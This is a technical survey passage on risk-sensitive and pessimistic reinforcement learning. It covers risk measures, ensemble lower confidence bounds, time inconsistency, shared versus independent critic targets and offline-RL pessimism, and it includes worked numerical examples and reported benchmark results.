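CVaR has all four properties. The mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation has all but monotonicity. Subtracting the variance instead also loses positive homogeneity, so the choice can change with the units of reward. Exponential utility is monotone, but its choices can also depend on the units. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that exponential utility is coherent only at its two extremes, where it reduces to the average or the worst case.

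The same arithmetic applies to an ensemble. If nine critics value an action at 10 and one values it at 110, the bound at β = 1 is −10, below every critic's estimate. The agent would choose an action that all ten critics value at −5 over this one. If the highest estimate rose to 210, the bound would fall to −30.

Raising one critic's estimate can lower the bound only if β is greater than 1/√(k − 1), where k is the number of critics. This is because an estimate can lie at most √(k − 1) standard deviations above the ensemble's mean, so raising it by one unit raises the mean by 1/k and the standard deviation by at most √(k − 1)/k. The limit on β is 1 for two critics, 0.5 for five and 0.33 for ten. TD3 and SAC stay within it because taking the smaller of two estimates is equivalent to setting β = 1. An agent with ten critics and β = 1 exceeds it.

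The rule can still be useful for ensembles. One estimate of 110 alongside nine estimates of 10 may mean that the critics are extrapolating badly, and then the nine may be wrong too. A designer who wants to avoid unreliable estimates therefore has a reason to penalise disagreement in either direction. But that is a judgement about the quality of the estimates. If each critic's estimate is a plausible value of the action, an agent that turns down the action for a certain 9 is making a mistake, however risk-averse its user is.

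Several repairs keep the form of the rule. Han and colleagues prove that a penalised mean is monotone only if the penalty is suitably limited. For rewards, it is enough that the deviation measure never exceeds the distance from the mean to the worst outcome and that its multiplier is at most 1. The standard deviation fails this condition for B, where it is 30 and the distance is 10. The lower semideviation, which counts only outcomes below the mean, meets the condition. In the example with ten critics it is √(0.9 × 10²), or 9.5, so the score becomes 10.5.

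Another repair stops counting gains above a cap. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of mean–variance whose utility curve becomes flat instead of turning down. With a weight of 0.1 on the variance, B's payoff of 110 counts as about 15.6, and B scores 10.3 instead of −70. The drawback is that the criterion ignores any gain above the cap. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) points out this weakness in monotone mean–variance preferences, an earlier repair that also caps high payoffs.

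### Judging a whole episode or each step

An agent that acts over many steps can apply a risk criterion once, to the total reward of the episode, or repeatedly, at every step. The choice makes no difference for the average, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Variances do not add up this way unless the rewards are uncorrelated.

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a two-step example. The agent can stop at once with nothing, or accept a first reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose a second reward of 0 or 1. If the variance of the total must be zero, a policy that depends only on the current state has to stop at once, for a total of 0, but a policy that also uses the first reward can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. Each reward under this second policy has a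 variance of 0.25, so step-by-step variance penalties would add up to 0.5, even though the rewards offset each other exactly and the total has zero variance.

The policy also turns down a free reward after good luck. The agent would still plan to do this if it had no limit on the variance and maximised the mean–variance score with λ = 3. Always taking the second reward gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5, a variance of 0.25 and a score of 0.75. Turning it down after a lucky start makes the total always 1, which gives a score of 1. But once the agent has received the first reward, it would take the second, because its remaining choice is between a certain 1 and a certain 0. This is called time inconsistency, where the plan that looks best at the start is not the one the agent would choose later. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that such an agent may deliberately seek losses after unexpectedly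 large rewards.

In this example, the inconsistency is connected to the problem with options A and B, since always taking the second reward never lowers the total. But monotone criteria can be inconsistent too. Suppose a coin toss pays 20 on heads and ends the episode, while tails leads to a choice between a certain 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. An agent that maximises CVaR over the worst 50% of episodes considers only those that begin with tails. The gamble gives these an average of 5, so the agent plans to gamble. But if tails comes up and the agent applies the same criterion to what remains, it takes the 4, because the worst half of the gamble pays 0.

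The agent could keep to its plan only by changing its risk level from 50% to 100% after the toss. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a proof that, under technical conditions, CVaR over a whole episode is consistent with a CVaR whose level varies over time, but notes that the right sequence of levels is hard to derive. Some methods track the level as part of the state, and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) investigates why one of them fails.

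The alternative is to apply the criterion at each step, to the value of the next state. In the coin example, an agent that does this with CVaR at 50% values the state after tails at 4, plans to take the 4 and later does so. However, its score for the gamble reflects only the worst quarter of episodes, because it takes the worst half twice. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) makes the general point that risk measures applied once are easy to interpret, while nested ones ensure time consistency but are hard to interpret.

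Exponential utility largely avoids the dilemma. Because exp(−η(r + G)) = exp(−ηr) × exp(−ηG), a reward r already received multiplies the utility of every remaining option by the same factor and does not change their ranking. If rewards are not discounted, the agent can therefore plan backwards from the end without remembering past rewards. Learning is harder, because the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. Granados and colleagues avoid this problem by training a second, deliberately pessimistic model of the environment, with a penalty for departing from the realistic one.

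A lower confidence bound inside the critics' targets penalises disagreement between critics at each step. It therefore differs from a penalty on the standard deviation of the episode's total reward, even though the formulas look alike.

### Why mean–variance problems are hard to solve

Matthew Sobel's 1982 formulas make it manageable to compute the variance of the discounted return under a fixed policy, but finding the best policy is much harder. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that Sobel's expressions are quadratic in the transition probabilities and do not lead to convex problems, in which any local optimum would also be a global one.

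They also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, and turns it into a decision problem for an agent. With probability 1/2 the episode ends immediately with a reward of 0. Otherwise the agent visits one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel, so finding a policy with zero variance means finding an equal division. This is easy for 3, 5 and 8, since 3 + 5 = 8, but each extra number doubles the possible combinations.

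The result concerns the worst case, and some algorithms work well on particular problems. In *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, Xia and Yu (2025) replace the unknown mean in the variance formula with a guess y. The agent then maximises E[R] − λE[(R − y)²], where R is the total reward. For a fixed y, ordinary dynamic programming can solve this if the state includes the reward accumulated so far. The algorithm then sets y to the mean of the new policy and repeats. Xia and Yu prove that it reaches a local optimum after finitely many rounds. In their experiments, it found the global optimum for portfolio selection and queue control, but only local optima for inventory management.

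A lower confidence bound avoids this difficulty because it addresses a different problem. The spread of an ensemble's estimates is easy to compute, but minimising it at each step does not minimise the variance of the total reward.

### Treating ignorance as risk

The criteria so far describe aversion to chance. In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) instead apply exponential utility to the agent's uncertainty about its environment. They argue that this suits tasks such as driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information.

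Their agent has a belief ξ that assigns a probability to each possible model of the environment. For each model it computes the expected return of a policy, applies the utility function to that expectation, and averages the results over the models. Conventional exponential utility would apply the function to the return instead. Suppose, as before, that two equally plausible models predict mean returns of 8 and 12, each with a normally distributed return whose standard deviation is 3. With η = 0.2, the epistemic score is 9.61, close to the mean of 10 minus 0.1 times the between-model variance of 4. Applying the utility to the return gives 8.71, because the penalty then covers the total variance of 13. If data later ruled out the model that predicts 8, the epistemic score would rise to 12, while the other would rise only to 11.1.

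The example shows that the conventional version responds to both chance and ignorance when the agent also averages over models, although Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe it as sensitive only to chance. Their epistemic version responds only to ignorance. For small η, it is a variance form of the lower confidence bound, with the variance taken across models instead of critics.

Their experiments provide little evidence that risk aversion helps. Over about 100 runs in a grid world, the risk-averse and neutral agents behaved almost identically, with a small difference in the number of falls. In an option-pricing task, the agent with a risk parameter of −0.001 was overly cautious, while those with −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary agent. A more negative value should have made an agent more cautious, so the differences may have come from the training procedure rather than the risk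 parameter.

CVaR can also penalise ignorance. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) apply it at each step to the agent's belief about the environment. They prove that with many observations, the value estimate is too low on average. When CVaR averages over the worst 10% of models, the deduction at each step is the discount factor times 1.755 times the standard error of the next state's estimated value. This deduction halves when the data quadruples. With enough data, a lower confidence bound therefore approximates a coherent measure of the agent's ignorance, provided that the spread matches the standard error. With little data, the belief can be as lopsided as option B, and the two can give different results.

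A Bayesian can object to all of these penalties. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that a Bayes-optimal agent is neutral towards ambiguity, meaning uncertainty whose probabilities are unknown. It gives each possible model a probability and maximises the average return over all of them, so disagreement between the models does not in itself affect its choice. Suppose one action has a mean return of either 8 or 12, with equal probability, and another is known to return 9.7. The Bayes-optimal agent takes the first, which averages 10. An agent using a lower confidence bound with β = 1 scores the first action at 8 and takes the second. If the probabilities are right, the penalty lowers the average return by 0.3.

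A thought experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg supports the other side. People choose between betting on the colour of a marble drawn from an urn with a known mixture of two colours and betting on one drawn from an urn with an unknown mixture. Many prefer the known urn. If they preferred it because they thought the other urn contained few marbles of the winning colour, they should switch urns when the other colour wins. They do not, so no single set of probabilities explains their choices. Their choices do make sense if they hold several possible beliefs and judge each bet by the belief under which it does worst. This is the same rule as taking the minimum over critics.

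Ellsberg's argument describes how people choose but doesn't settle whether they should choose that way. Grau-Moya and colleagues report that some consider an agent irrational if it cannot assign probabilities, but others think it is not sensible to act confidently on invented ones. The second view is somewhat persuasive for deep reinforcement learning, because an ensemble of critics does not represent a carefully chosen belief. If the penalty is meant to correct overestimation, the right β depends on the size of that bias rather than on the user's attitude to risk.

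Grau-Moya and colleagues propose letting the agent learn how to respond to disagreement in an ensemble. They train the ensemble on familiar situations, then train a further policy that sees the ensemble's value estimates in both familiar and unfamiliar ones. This policy learns to be cautious when the ensemble disagrees if disagreement has usually preceded low payoffs, and to seek out such situations if it has usually preceded high ones. Using a fixed positive β means assuming that disagreement predicts low payoffs everywhere.

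### A risk-averse driver and a risk-seeking adversary

In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) used a driving simulator to test a penalty on disagreement. Their network had ten output branches, or heads, each acting as a critic. The driver scored each action by its value estimate minus 0.1 times the variance across the heads. A second agent, the adversary, tried to make the car crash. It added the same term instead of subtracting it, so it favoured actions on which its own heads disagreed. The driver trained alone for 550,000 steps, after which the adversary took control for one step after every ten of the driver's.

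The car earned small rewards for steady progress along the track and lost 2.5 points for being stuck or damaged. The table shows the average catastrophe score per episode, where zero is best. In the tests, the researchers left the car undisturbed, replaced one action in every eleven with a random one, or let a trained adversary choose that action.

| Disturbance in training | Risk term | Undisturbed test | Random test | Adversarial test |
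|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single network | No | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| None, ten heads | No | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random | No | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random | Yes | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | No | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary | Yes | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

When training included an adversary, the risk terms improved the score in the adversarial test from −1.0 to −0.1. Each penalised step subtracts 2.5 points, so these steps fell from one every 2.5 episodes to one every 25. But the risk terms changed the adversary as well as the driver. Training against an adversary that seeks out uncertain situations gives the driver different practice, which could account for much of the improvement.

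The agents trained with random disturbance allow a cleaner comparison because only the driver had a risk term. That term improved the score in the random test from −1.0 to −0.4 but made almost no difference in the adversarial test, where the scores were −2.0 and −2.1. The benefit of the driver's risk term therefore appears to depend on the type of disturbance.

The experiment also does not show what happens when a deployed agent avoids disagreement, because the driver chose actions by the plain mean of the ten heads during testing. The critics' training targets contained no penalty either, so the risk term could affect the final driver only through the experience gathered during training.

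### Separate terms for chance and ignorance

Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, note that Pan and colleagues' method has no theoretical guarantees, and combine its penalty with exponential utility. Their agent keeps several tables of value estimates. It applies the utility function when updating each table, which makes it averse to chance. When choosing actions, it subtracts a multiple of the variance across the tables. They prove that all the tables converge to the same risk-averse solution if the agent visits every state and action infinitely often. The variance across the tables then vanishes, so the variance penalty affects the agent's choices only while it is learning. The proof does not cover their practical version with an adversary.

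Wang and colleagues make a similar division for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Their algorithms evaluate chance with a monotone criterion such as CVaR, chosen to match the user's attitude to risk, then subtract a separate penalty for limited data. This penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of times the data contain the action in that state.

With this approach, aversion to chance can itself increase the need for data. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall when risk is applied at each step. For CVaR, the bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/α and falls with the square root of the number of recorded episodes. An agent that cares about the worst 10% of cases (α = 0.1) may therefore need about 100 times as many episodes as a risk-neutral one for the same guarantee, although it may do better than the guarantee in practice.

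## How does the penalty behave over many time steps?

A value estimate is uncertain if the agent is unsure about any state it will reach later. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this value uncertainty from myopic uncertainty, which concerns only the next reward or state. To carry later uncertainty back to earlier states, each critic in an ensemble can learn from its own target, with the penalty applied only at the end, or all critics can learn from one shared target that already contains the penalty. Sharing the target usually makes the total penalty larger, but it sometimes turns the penalty into a bonus.

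### Own targets and shared targets

Suppose two critics value the next state and action at 8 and 14, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. If each critic uses its own estimate, the targets are 8.2 and 13.6, so the critics also disagree about the earlier state. A lower confidence bound computed there then reflects their disagreement about what comes later. If they share a target with β = 1, both learn 8.2. The uncertainty has lowered the value they learn, but it no longer appears as disagreement between them.

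When the critics in an ensemble share a target, their spread at a state measures only how differently they fit that target. According to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, training on a shared target can collapse all the critics' estimates to a single point, unless the designer stops training early or adds a term that keeps them apart.

The two methods also add up uncertainty differently. Consider a ten-step path without discounting, where the critics' errors about each step's reward have a standard deviation of 1. With shared targets, the agent subtracts β at the last step, passes the lowered value back, and subtracts another β at each earlier step, so the total penalty at the start is 10β.

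With independent targets, each critic adds up its own ten errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, they partly cancel. The variance of the sum is 10, so the spread at the start is √10 and the penalty is about 3.2β. If the errors at any two steps have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55 and the penalty is about 7.4β. It reaches 10β only if each critic makes the same error at all ten steps.

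This difference can change what the agent does. Suppose a one-step path has an estimated reward of 5 with a spread of 1, and the ten-step path has an estimated total reward of 12. At β = 1, the one-step path scores 4. The ten-step path scores 8.8 with independent targets and uncorrelated errors, but only 2 with shared targets, so an agent using shared targets takes the one-step path. On an endless path with γ = 0.99, the penalty approaches 100β with shared targets and about 7.1β with independent targets and uncorrelated errors. A value of β chosen for one method is therefore unlikely to suit the other.

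### How a shared penalty becomes a bonus

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, proved that shared targets can also fail in the opposite direction. Their theorem concerns infinitely wide neural networks, because the outcome of training them has an exact formula. All the critics learn from the same fixed dataset and evaluate the same fixed policy, differing only in their random starting weights.

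Each record in the dataset contains a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Training fits the critics to targets at the recorded states and actions. Computing those targets requires values at the next states for the actions the policy would take there. The data may not include these state-action pairs, so the critics have to generalise. A matrix C describes how they do so. Its entry in row p and column q is the amount by which the estimate at the next state of record p rises when the target of record q rises by 1.

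After one round of training on a list of targets y, critic i's estimates at the next states are

estimates = C × y + eᵢ

Here eᵢ is what remains of the critic's random starting values after training. It averages zero over the ensemble and has standard deviation a at each next state.

With independent targets, critic i computes y from the rewards r and its own estimates. Substituting the formula into itself round after round gives

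estimates = (1 + γC + γ²C² + …) × (C × r + eᵢ)

The sum in brackets carries rewards and leftover errors back through the recorded steps. The agent takes the standard deviation only afterwards, so the penalty is

β × standard deviation of [(1 + γC + γ²C² + …) × eᵢ]

With shared targets, every critic receives the same y, so the spread in each round is just a. The agent subtracts β × a, puts the lowered values into the next targets and repeats. The penalty becomes

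β × (1 + γC + γ²C² + …) × a

A standard deviation cannot be negative, so the independent penalty never raises a value. The shared penalty is a weighted sum of standard deviations, and some weights can be negative because C can have negative entries. Both formulas require γ times the norm of C to be below 1, or the estimates may grow without limit.

Negative entries are common in extrapolation. Extending a straight line through measurements at x = 1 and x = 2 to x = 0 gives twice the first measurement minus the second, so raising the second measurement by 1 lowers the extrapolated value by 1.

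In an example with two records, γ = 0.9, β = 1, and the only non-zero entry of C is −1, in row 1 and column 2. The leftover spreads are 0.5 at the first next state and 1 at the second. C² is zero, so the sum stops at 1 + γC.

With shared targets, the penalty of 1 at the second state lowers the second record's target by 0.9. Because of the entry of −1, this raises the estimate at the first state by 0.9. The first state's own penalty subtracts only 0.5, so its value is 0.4 higher than it would be without pessimism. Raising β to 4 increases this bonus to 1.6.

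With independent targets, critic i's error at the first state is its leftover error there minus 0.9 times its leftover error at the second state. If the two leftover errors are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of critic i's error at the first state is √(0.25 + 0.81), or 1.03, and the penalty lowers the value by 1.03. With other correlations, the reduction is between 0.4 and 1.4.

If C has no negative entries, the reversal cannot happen. The shared penalty is then at least as large as the independent one, as on the ten-step path, because the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. An agent that stores each value in its own table cell has no negative entries in C, since changing one cell does not lower another, so the reversal is a consequence of generalisation.

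To check whether such cases are easy to find, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with linear critics. Each dataset had five episodes of five steps, states and actions were lists of 30 random numbers, and γ was 0.5. After they excluded problems that broke the condition on C, 221 had a positive term (a bonus) for at least one next state. The reversal can therefore occur without a carefully constructed example. But the count is weak evidence of how often it occurs in practical tasks, because a bonus at one of 25 next states may not mislead the policy, and next states in these problems were pure noise.

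### Independent targets in the ant mazes

The same researchers built MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), an algorithm for learning from fixed datasets. It trains N critics, each on its own target, and trains the policy to choose actions with a high lower confidence bound. An optional term, with weight α, raises the critics' estimates for recorded actions and lowers them for the policy's own actions. The researchers found this term useful when the data covered a narrow range of behaviour or when small deviations could make a robot fall.

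The main test of MSG used simulated mazes in which a four-legged robot, the ant, must walk from one corner to the opposite one. The datasets contain runs along arbitrary paths, so the agent has to combine pieces of different runs. Because the only reward is a 1 for reaching the goal, value estimates have to propagate back from the goal over many steps. The table compares MSG with IQL (implicit Q-learning), the best earlier method on most of these tasks. Each maze has two datasets, and scores are roughly the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

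| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Small, diverse | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The gains are largest in the large mazes, where the number of critics also matters most. The comparison favours MSG somewhat, because its scores come from the best of eight settings for each dataset, while IQL's scores come from its own paper. This probably doesn't explain all of the 33-point gap on the large "play" dataset.

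Switching from independent to shared targets changed only two lines of code. Agents trained with either a shared lower confidence bound or a shared minimum failed completely in the medium and large mazes, with both 4 and 64 critics. This is strong evidence that independence mattered in these tasks, although the shared-target variants had only two training runs per setting.

It is weaker evidence that the shared penalty had turned into a bonus. MSG used multipliers of 4 and 8. If the shared version used them too, its penalty on a ten-step path with uncorrelated errors would have been 40 or 80, compared with about 13 or 25 for MSG. Excessive pessimism could therefore explain the failure just as well. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to tune β separately for shared targets or measure the sign of the penalty during training.

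With 64 independent critic networks, training ran at 11% of the speed of a single critic. Three other ensembles needed less computation because their members shared most of their weights. One of these, a single network with 64 output heads, trained at 88% of the single-critic speed. The weight-sharing ensembles were competitive on simpler walking tasks but failed at most settings in the mazes. Sharing weights, like sharing targets, correlates the critics' errors, which may be why the spread was less useful in the mazes.

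### Where shared targets work well

The results on simple locomotion tasks, in which three simulated robots have to run or hop forward, are much less favourable to the theory. The MSG paper is inconsistent about how well a shared minimum performed with four critics. The main text reports that it performed about as well as MSG, but the appendix describes it as much worse than MSG and about as good as a single critic. With 64 critics, the shared minimum did clearly worse than with four on 7 of the 12 datasets, while MSG's performance did not change. A shared lower confidence bound with four critics did worse than no ensemble.

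The size of the penalty may explain this too. Under the approximation for normal draws, the minimum is about 1.0 standard deviation below the mean with 4 critics and about 2.3 with 64. Shared targets subtract this amount again at every step.

An and colleagues nevertheless obtained good results from shared minima with even more critics. On 18 locomotion datasets, scored so that 100 represents an expert, their many-critic version of SAC (SAC-N) averaged 84.5. Ordinary SAC with two critics averaged 16.2, and CQL (conservative Q-learning), a leading method that explicitly lowers the values of unrecorded actions, averaged 73.7. With ten critics, SAC-N's penalty was also consistently much larger, as it should be, for random actions than for actions like those in the dataset.

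Five or fewer critics were enough for datasets recorded throughout another agent's training, but some datasets for the hopping robot required hundreds. If the right penalty differs this much between datasets, a test with exactly 64 critics could easily show a drop on some of them. This may explain why the two papers' results differ, although the papers also differ in other details of training.

SAC-N did less well with a simulated robotic hand. Trained to align a pen from 25 human demonstrations (5,000 recorded steps), it scored 9.5, while CQL scored 35.2 and copying the demonstrations scored 25.8. On a larger dataset for the same task, half of it produced by a policy that imitated the humans, SAC-N scored 64.1 and CQL 27.2. An and colleagues suggest that the first dataset's small size contributed to SAC-N's low score on it. Adding a term that makes the critics more diverse raised that score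 to 52.1.

Shared targets can work even in a small maze-like problem. Ghasemipour and colleagues built a line from −1 to 1 on which the policy always moves right and earns a reward near the right end. They deleted all data from the middle third. Uncertainty should be low to the right of the gap, grow leftward across it, and then stay level, because every path from the left crosses the whole gap. Independent critics produced this pattern, and critics with shared targets approximated the independent lower bound reasonably well.

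The same problem exposed a limitation of the theorem. Widening the networks under the scaling that the proof assumes shrank the spread and removed the useful pattern. The pattern survived under a different scaling that lets very wide networks keep learning new features. The theorem correctly identifies a defect in shared targets, but the practical success of independent targets depends on behaviour that the theorem's infinitely wide networks lack.

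A more recent approach keeps the shared target but makes it less pessimistic. The usual minimum takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, even if no single critic gives all those low estimates. Suppose one critic values two actions at 10 and 6, another values them at 6 and 10, and the policy picks each action half the time. The separate minima give the policy a value of 6, although both critics value it at 8. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces the separate minima with a minimum over a set of joint estimates, and SAC-N is the special case in which the set is a box. In this example, a set containing only the two critics' estimates and the mixtures between them gives 8. The paper reports better results than earlier ensemble methods, but its target is still shared, so lowered values still pass from step to step.

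### The uncertainty Bellman equation

An agent can also learn the variance directly, with a separate equation that carries it through time. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, start from a Bayesian belief about the environment. They measure the agent's ignorance by the variance of a policy's value across the plausible environments. Their equation has the same form as the one for ordinary values:

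u(now) = ν(now) + γ² × average u(next)

The local uncertainty ν comes from limited data about this step's reward and next state. The discount appears as γ² because multiplying a number by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The agent adds variances along the path and takes the square root only when it needs a standard deviation. On the ten-step path with uncorrelated errors, this gives a variance of u = 10 and a standard deviation of 3.2, the same as with independent critics.

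O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that the solution u is never smaller than the true variance of the values. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that no state recurs within an episode. In tasks of fixed length, treating the same state at different times as different states satisfies the second condition.

The bound can be very loose, because the local term allows for the worst effect that a mistaken transition could have. For a table of values, they bound it by

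ν ≤ (σ² + Q² × S) / n

where σ² is the variance of the reward, Q is the largest possible value, S is the number of possible next states and n is the number of visits. With σ² = 1, Q = 10, S = 5 and n = 100, this is 5.01, or a standard deviation of 2.2. The standard error of the average reward after 100 visits is only 0.1. As a penalty, such a bound would be safe but often far too cautious.

The equation was used to encourage exploration, by adding random multiples of √u to the values. One experiment compared an action that gives a single reward with an action that starts a chain of ten smaller ones. The total uncertainty was the same for both, but the common method of adding a standard deviation at every step overstated the chain's uncertainty by a factor of √10. An agent using that method had to try the chain ten times as often to make the two bonuses equal, and took much longer to learn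 that the single reward was better. A shared lower bound subtracts the same overstated uncertainty, so it undervalues long chains.

On 57 Atari games, the version that carried uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time reached a median score of 126% of a human expert's. A standard deep Q-network reached 79%, and one with a bonus proportional to the local standard deviation reached 77%. These games violate the theorem's conditions, so the result supports the equation only as a rule of thumb. Some of the gain may also have come from differences in how the agents chose their actions.

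### Computing the variance exactly

In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) found a local term that makes the equation's solution exactly equal to the variance of the values over the agent's belief about the environment. They assume that states do not repeat and that what the agent believes about one state and action is independent of what it believes about the others.

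The following problem uses the numbers from their toy example. From the start, the agent reaches a second state with probability either 0.7 or 0.6, and otherwise earns nothing. From the second state, it earns 100 with probability either 0.5 or 0.4. All four combinations are equally plausible, and they give the start a value of 35, 28, 30 or 24. These values have a mean of 29.25 and a variance of 15.7.

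An earlier version of the equation, already tighter than the original, gives 21.3. It adds two amounts:

- Ignorance about the first probability contributes 5.1. The probability has a variance of 0.0025, and the second state is worth 45 on average, so this is 0.0025 × 45².
- Ignorance about the second state contributes 16.25. Its value is either 50 or 40, so its variance is 25, and the agent reaches it with an average probability of 0.65.

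The second amount is too high. The value of the start state is the probability of reaching the second state times that state's value, so the variance of 25 should be multiplied by the average squared probability, 0.425, which gives 10.6 and a total of 15.7. The older equation overstates the variance by 36% and the standard deviation by 17%.

The exact equation corrects this by subtracting the average variation due to chance from the total variation in the next state's value. The local term at the start is then −0.6, even though a variance cannot be negative. If the environment and the policy are deterministic, the correction is zero and the older bound is exact.

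In two grid worlds that require exploration, an agent that used the exact equation accumulated less regret (reward lost relative to the best policy) than agents that used the looser bound or the plain variance of an ensemble. One of these worlds let the agent revisit states, so the method worked somewhat beyond its assumptions. But avoiding negative variances required a lower limit on the local terms, which turned the exact result back into an upper bound.

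The exact equation could not be used with neural networks because the local terms it requires were often around 0.001, too small to train a network on reliably. QU-SAC, the algorithm for larger problems, replaces these terms with the full variance across an ensemble of critics. Each critic learns from its own target, on simulated experience from its own model of the environment, so the variance across them already includes uncertainty about later steps. Adding this variance at every step therefore counts later uncertainty repeatedly. On the ten-step path, the variances are 10 at the first step, 9 at the second and so on down to 1, which add up to 55, so the standard deviation at the start is 7.4 instead of 3.2.

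The inflated estimate worked reasonably well as a penalty. On 12 locomotion datasets, QU-SAC averaged 70.4 without taking a minimum over critics and 70.2 with a minimum over two, so the extra pessimism did not help on average. MOPO, an older method that penalises uncertainty in its models, averaged 66.8 in the researchers' own version, while CBOP, the strongest competitor, averaged 79.3. Without the minimum, QU-SAC did far better on the hopping robot with this estimate than with the alternatives, which included the ensemble's variance without further propagation. These results favour carrying uncertainty through time, but they do not show that an exact variance is the best penalty, because the deep version did not compute one.

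### Replacing the ensemble

Zanger and colleagues point out that two problems with uncertainty Bellman equations remain open. Bounds computed without a model of the environment may be loose, and a neural network that learns an upper bound can underestimate it, so that it is no longer an upper bound. Their own method, UVU, avoids both the equation and the ensemble. It starts with a fixed network g whose weights are random, and treats g's outputs as if they were the correct values of some task. The rewards of that invented task have to be

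reward = g(now) − γ × g(next)

A second network learns values from these rewards by the usual bootstrapping. It can recover g only where the data cover everything the policy will do, so the squared difference between the two networks measures the uncertainty.

Suppose the policy takes an unrecorded action at the third state of a chain, and the second network has an error of 1 there. With γ = 0.7, its error is 0.7 at the second state and 0.49 at the first, even if the dataset covers both steps. Disagreement in an ensemble with independent targets propagates back in the same way. Zanger and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks, the squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained critics. In grid-world tests where the agent had to learn from fixed data and reject tasks it could not perform, UVU did about as well as large ensembles with much less computation.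 It could therefore make independent penalties practical, although these tests did not include the ant mazes.

Bootstrapping can corrupt the uncertainty estimate. A common way to keep critics diverse is to add a different fixed random function to each one. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) show in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* that, under standard training, differences in the random function between successive states act as extra reward. They instead learn the average value from real rewards only, and use separate networks to cancel the random functions on familiar data and carry whatever remains back to earlier states. When they evaluated a fixed policy for swinging up a pole on a cart, this method identified unfamiliar states better and gave more accurate value estimates.

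For exploration, they found that carrying back the absolute size of the remaining errors worked better than carrying back the errors themselves. Absolute errors cannot cancel, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, as a shared penalty does on the ten-step path. An exploring agent can correct an exaggerated bonus by visiting the states concerned, but an agent that subtracts the same quantity would avoid those states, so the exaggeration could persist.

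## Why does the penalty help an agent that learns from fixed data, and when does it not?

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot test its estimates, so it keeps overrating the same actions. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation errors, the agent will do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover thoroughly. This guarantee is weak when the data cover only poor actions, and agents without a penalty can then do better. Pessimistic agents can also behave well even when the rewards are wrong, so some of their good behaviour comes from the way people collect data.

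### Errors that nothing corrects

When an agent that can still act overrates an action, it tries that action, receives less reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset with no further interaction, so the agent cannot test its estimates this way. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that overestimates of actions outside the data receive no corrective signal. Further training cannot correct these errors because it reuses the same records, and bootstrapping spreads them to earlier states.

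Actions with few records cause a similar problem. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate this with a bandit, a task in which the agent makes a single choice among several arms. Suppose one arm pays 0.5 on average and has 10,000 records, while 99 other arms pay 0 on average and have one record each. Every payoff has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 99 single payoffs is about 2.5 on average, so an agent that picks the arm with the highest average recorded payoff almost always picks one of the 99. A million more records of the good arm would not change this, because the errors are in the estimates for the other arms.

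Now suppose the agent subtracts 3/√n from each arm's average, where n is the number of records for that arm. The good arm's average falls by 0.03 and the others fall by 3. The agent picks a worthless arm only if that arm's single payoff exceeds about 3.47, and the chance that this happens for any of the 99 is about 1 in 40.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general version of this. Suppose an agent picks the option with the highest estimate. For any option x, its loss compared with the best option is at most

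(how much worse x is than the best option) + (how much the agent underestimates x) + (the largest overestimate of any option)

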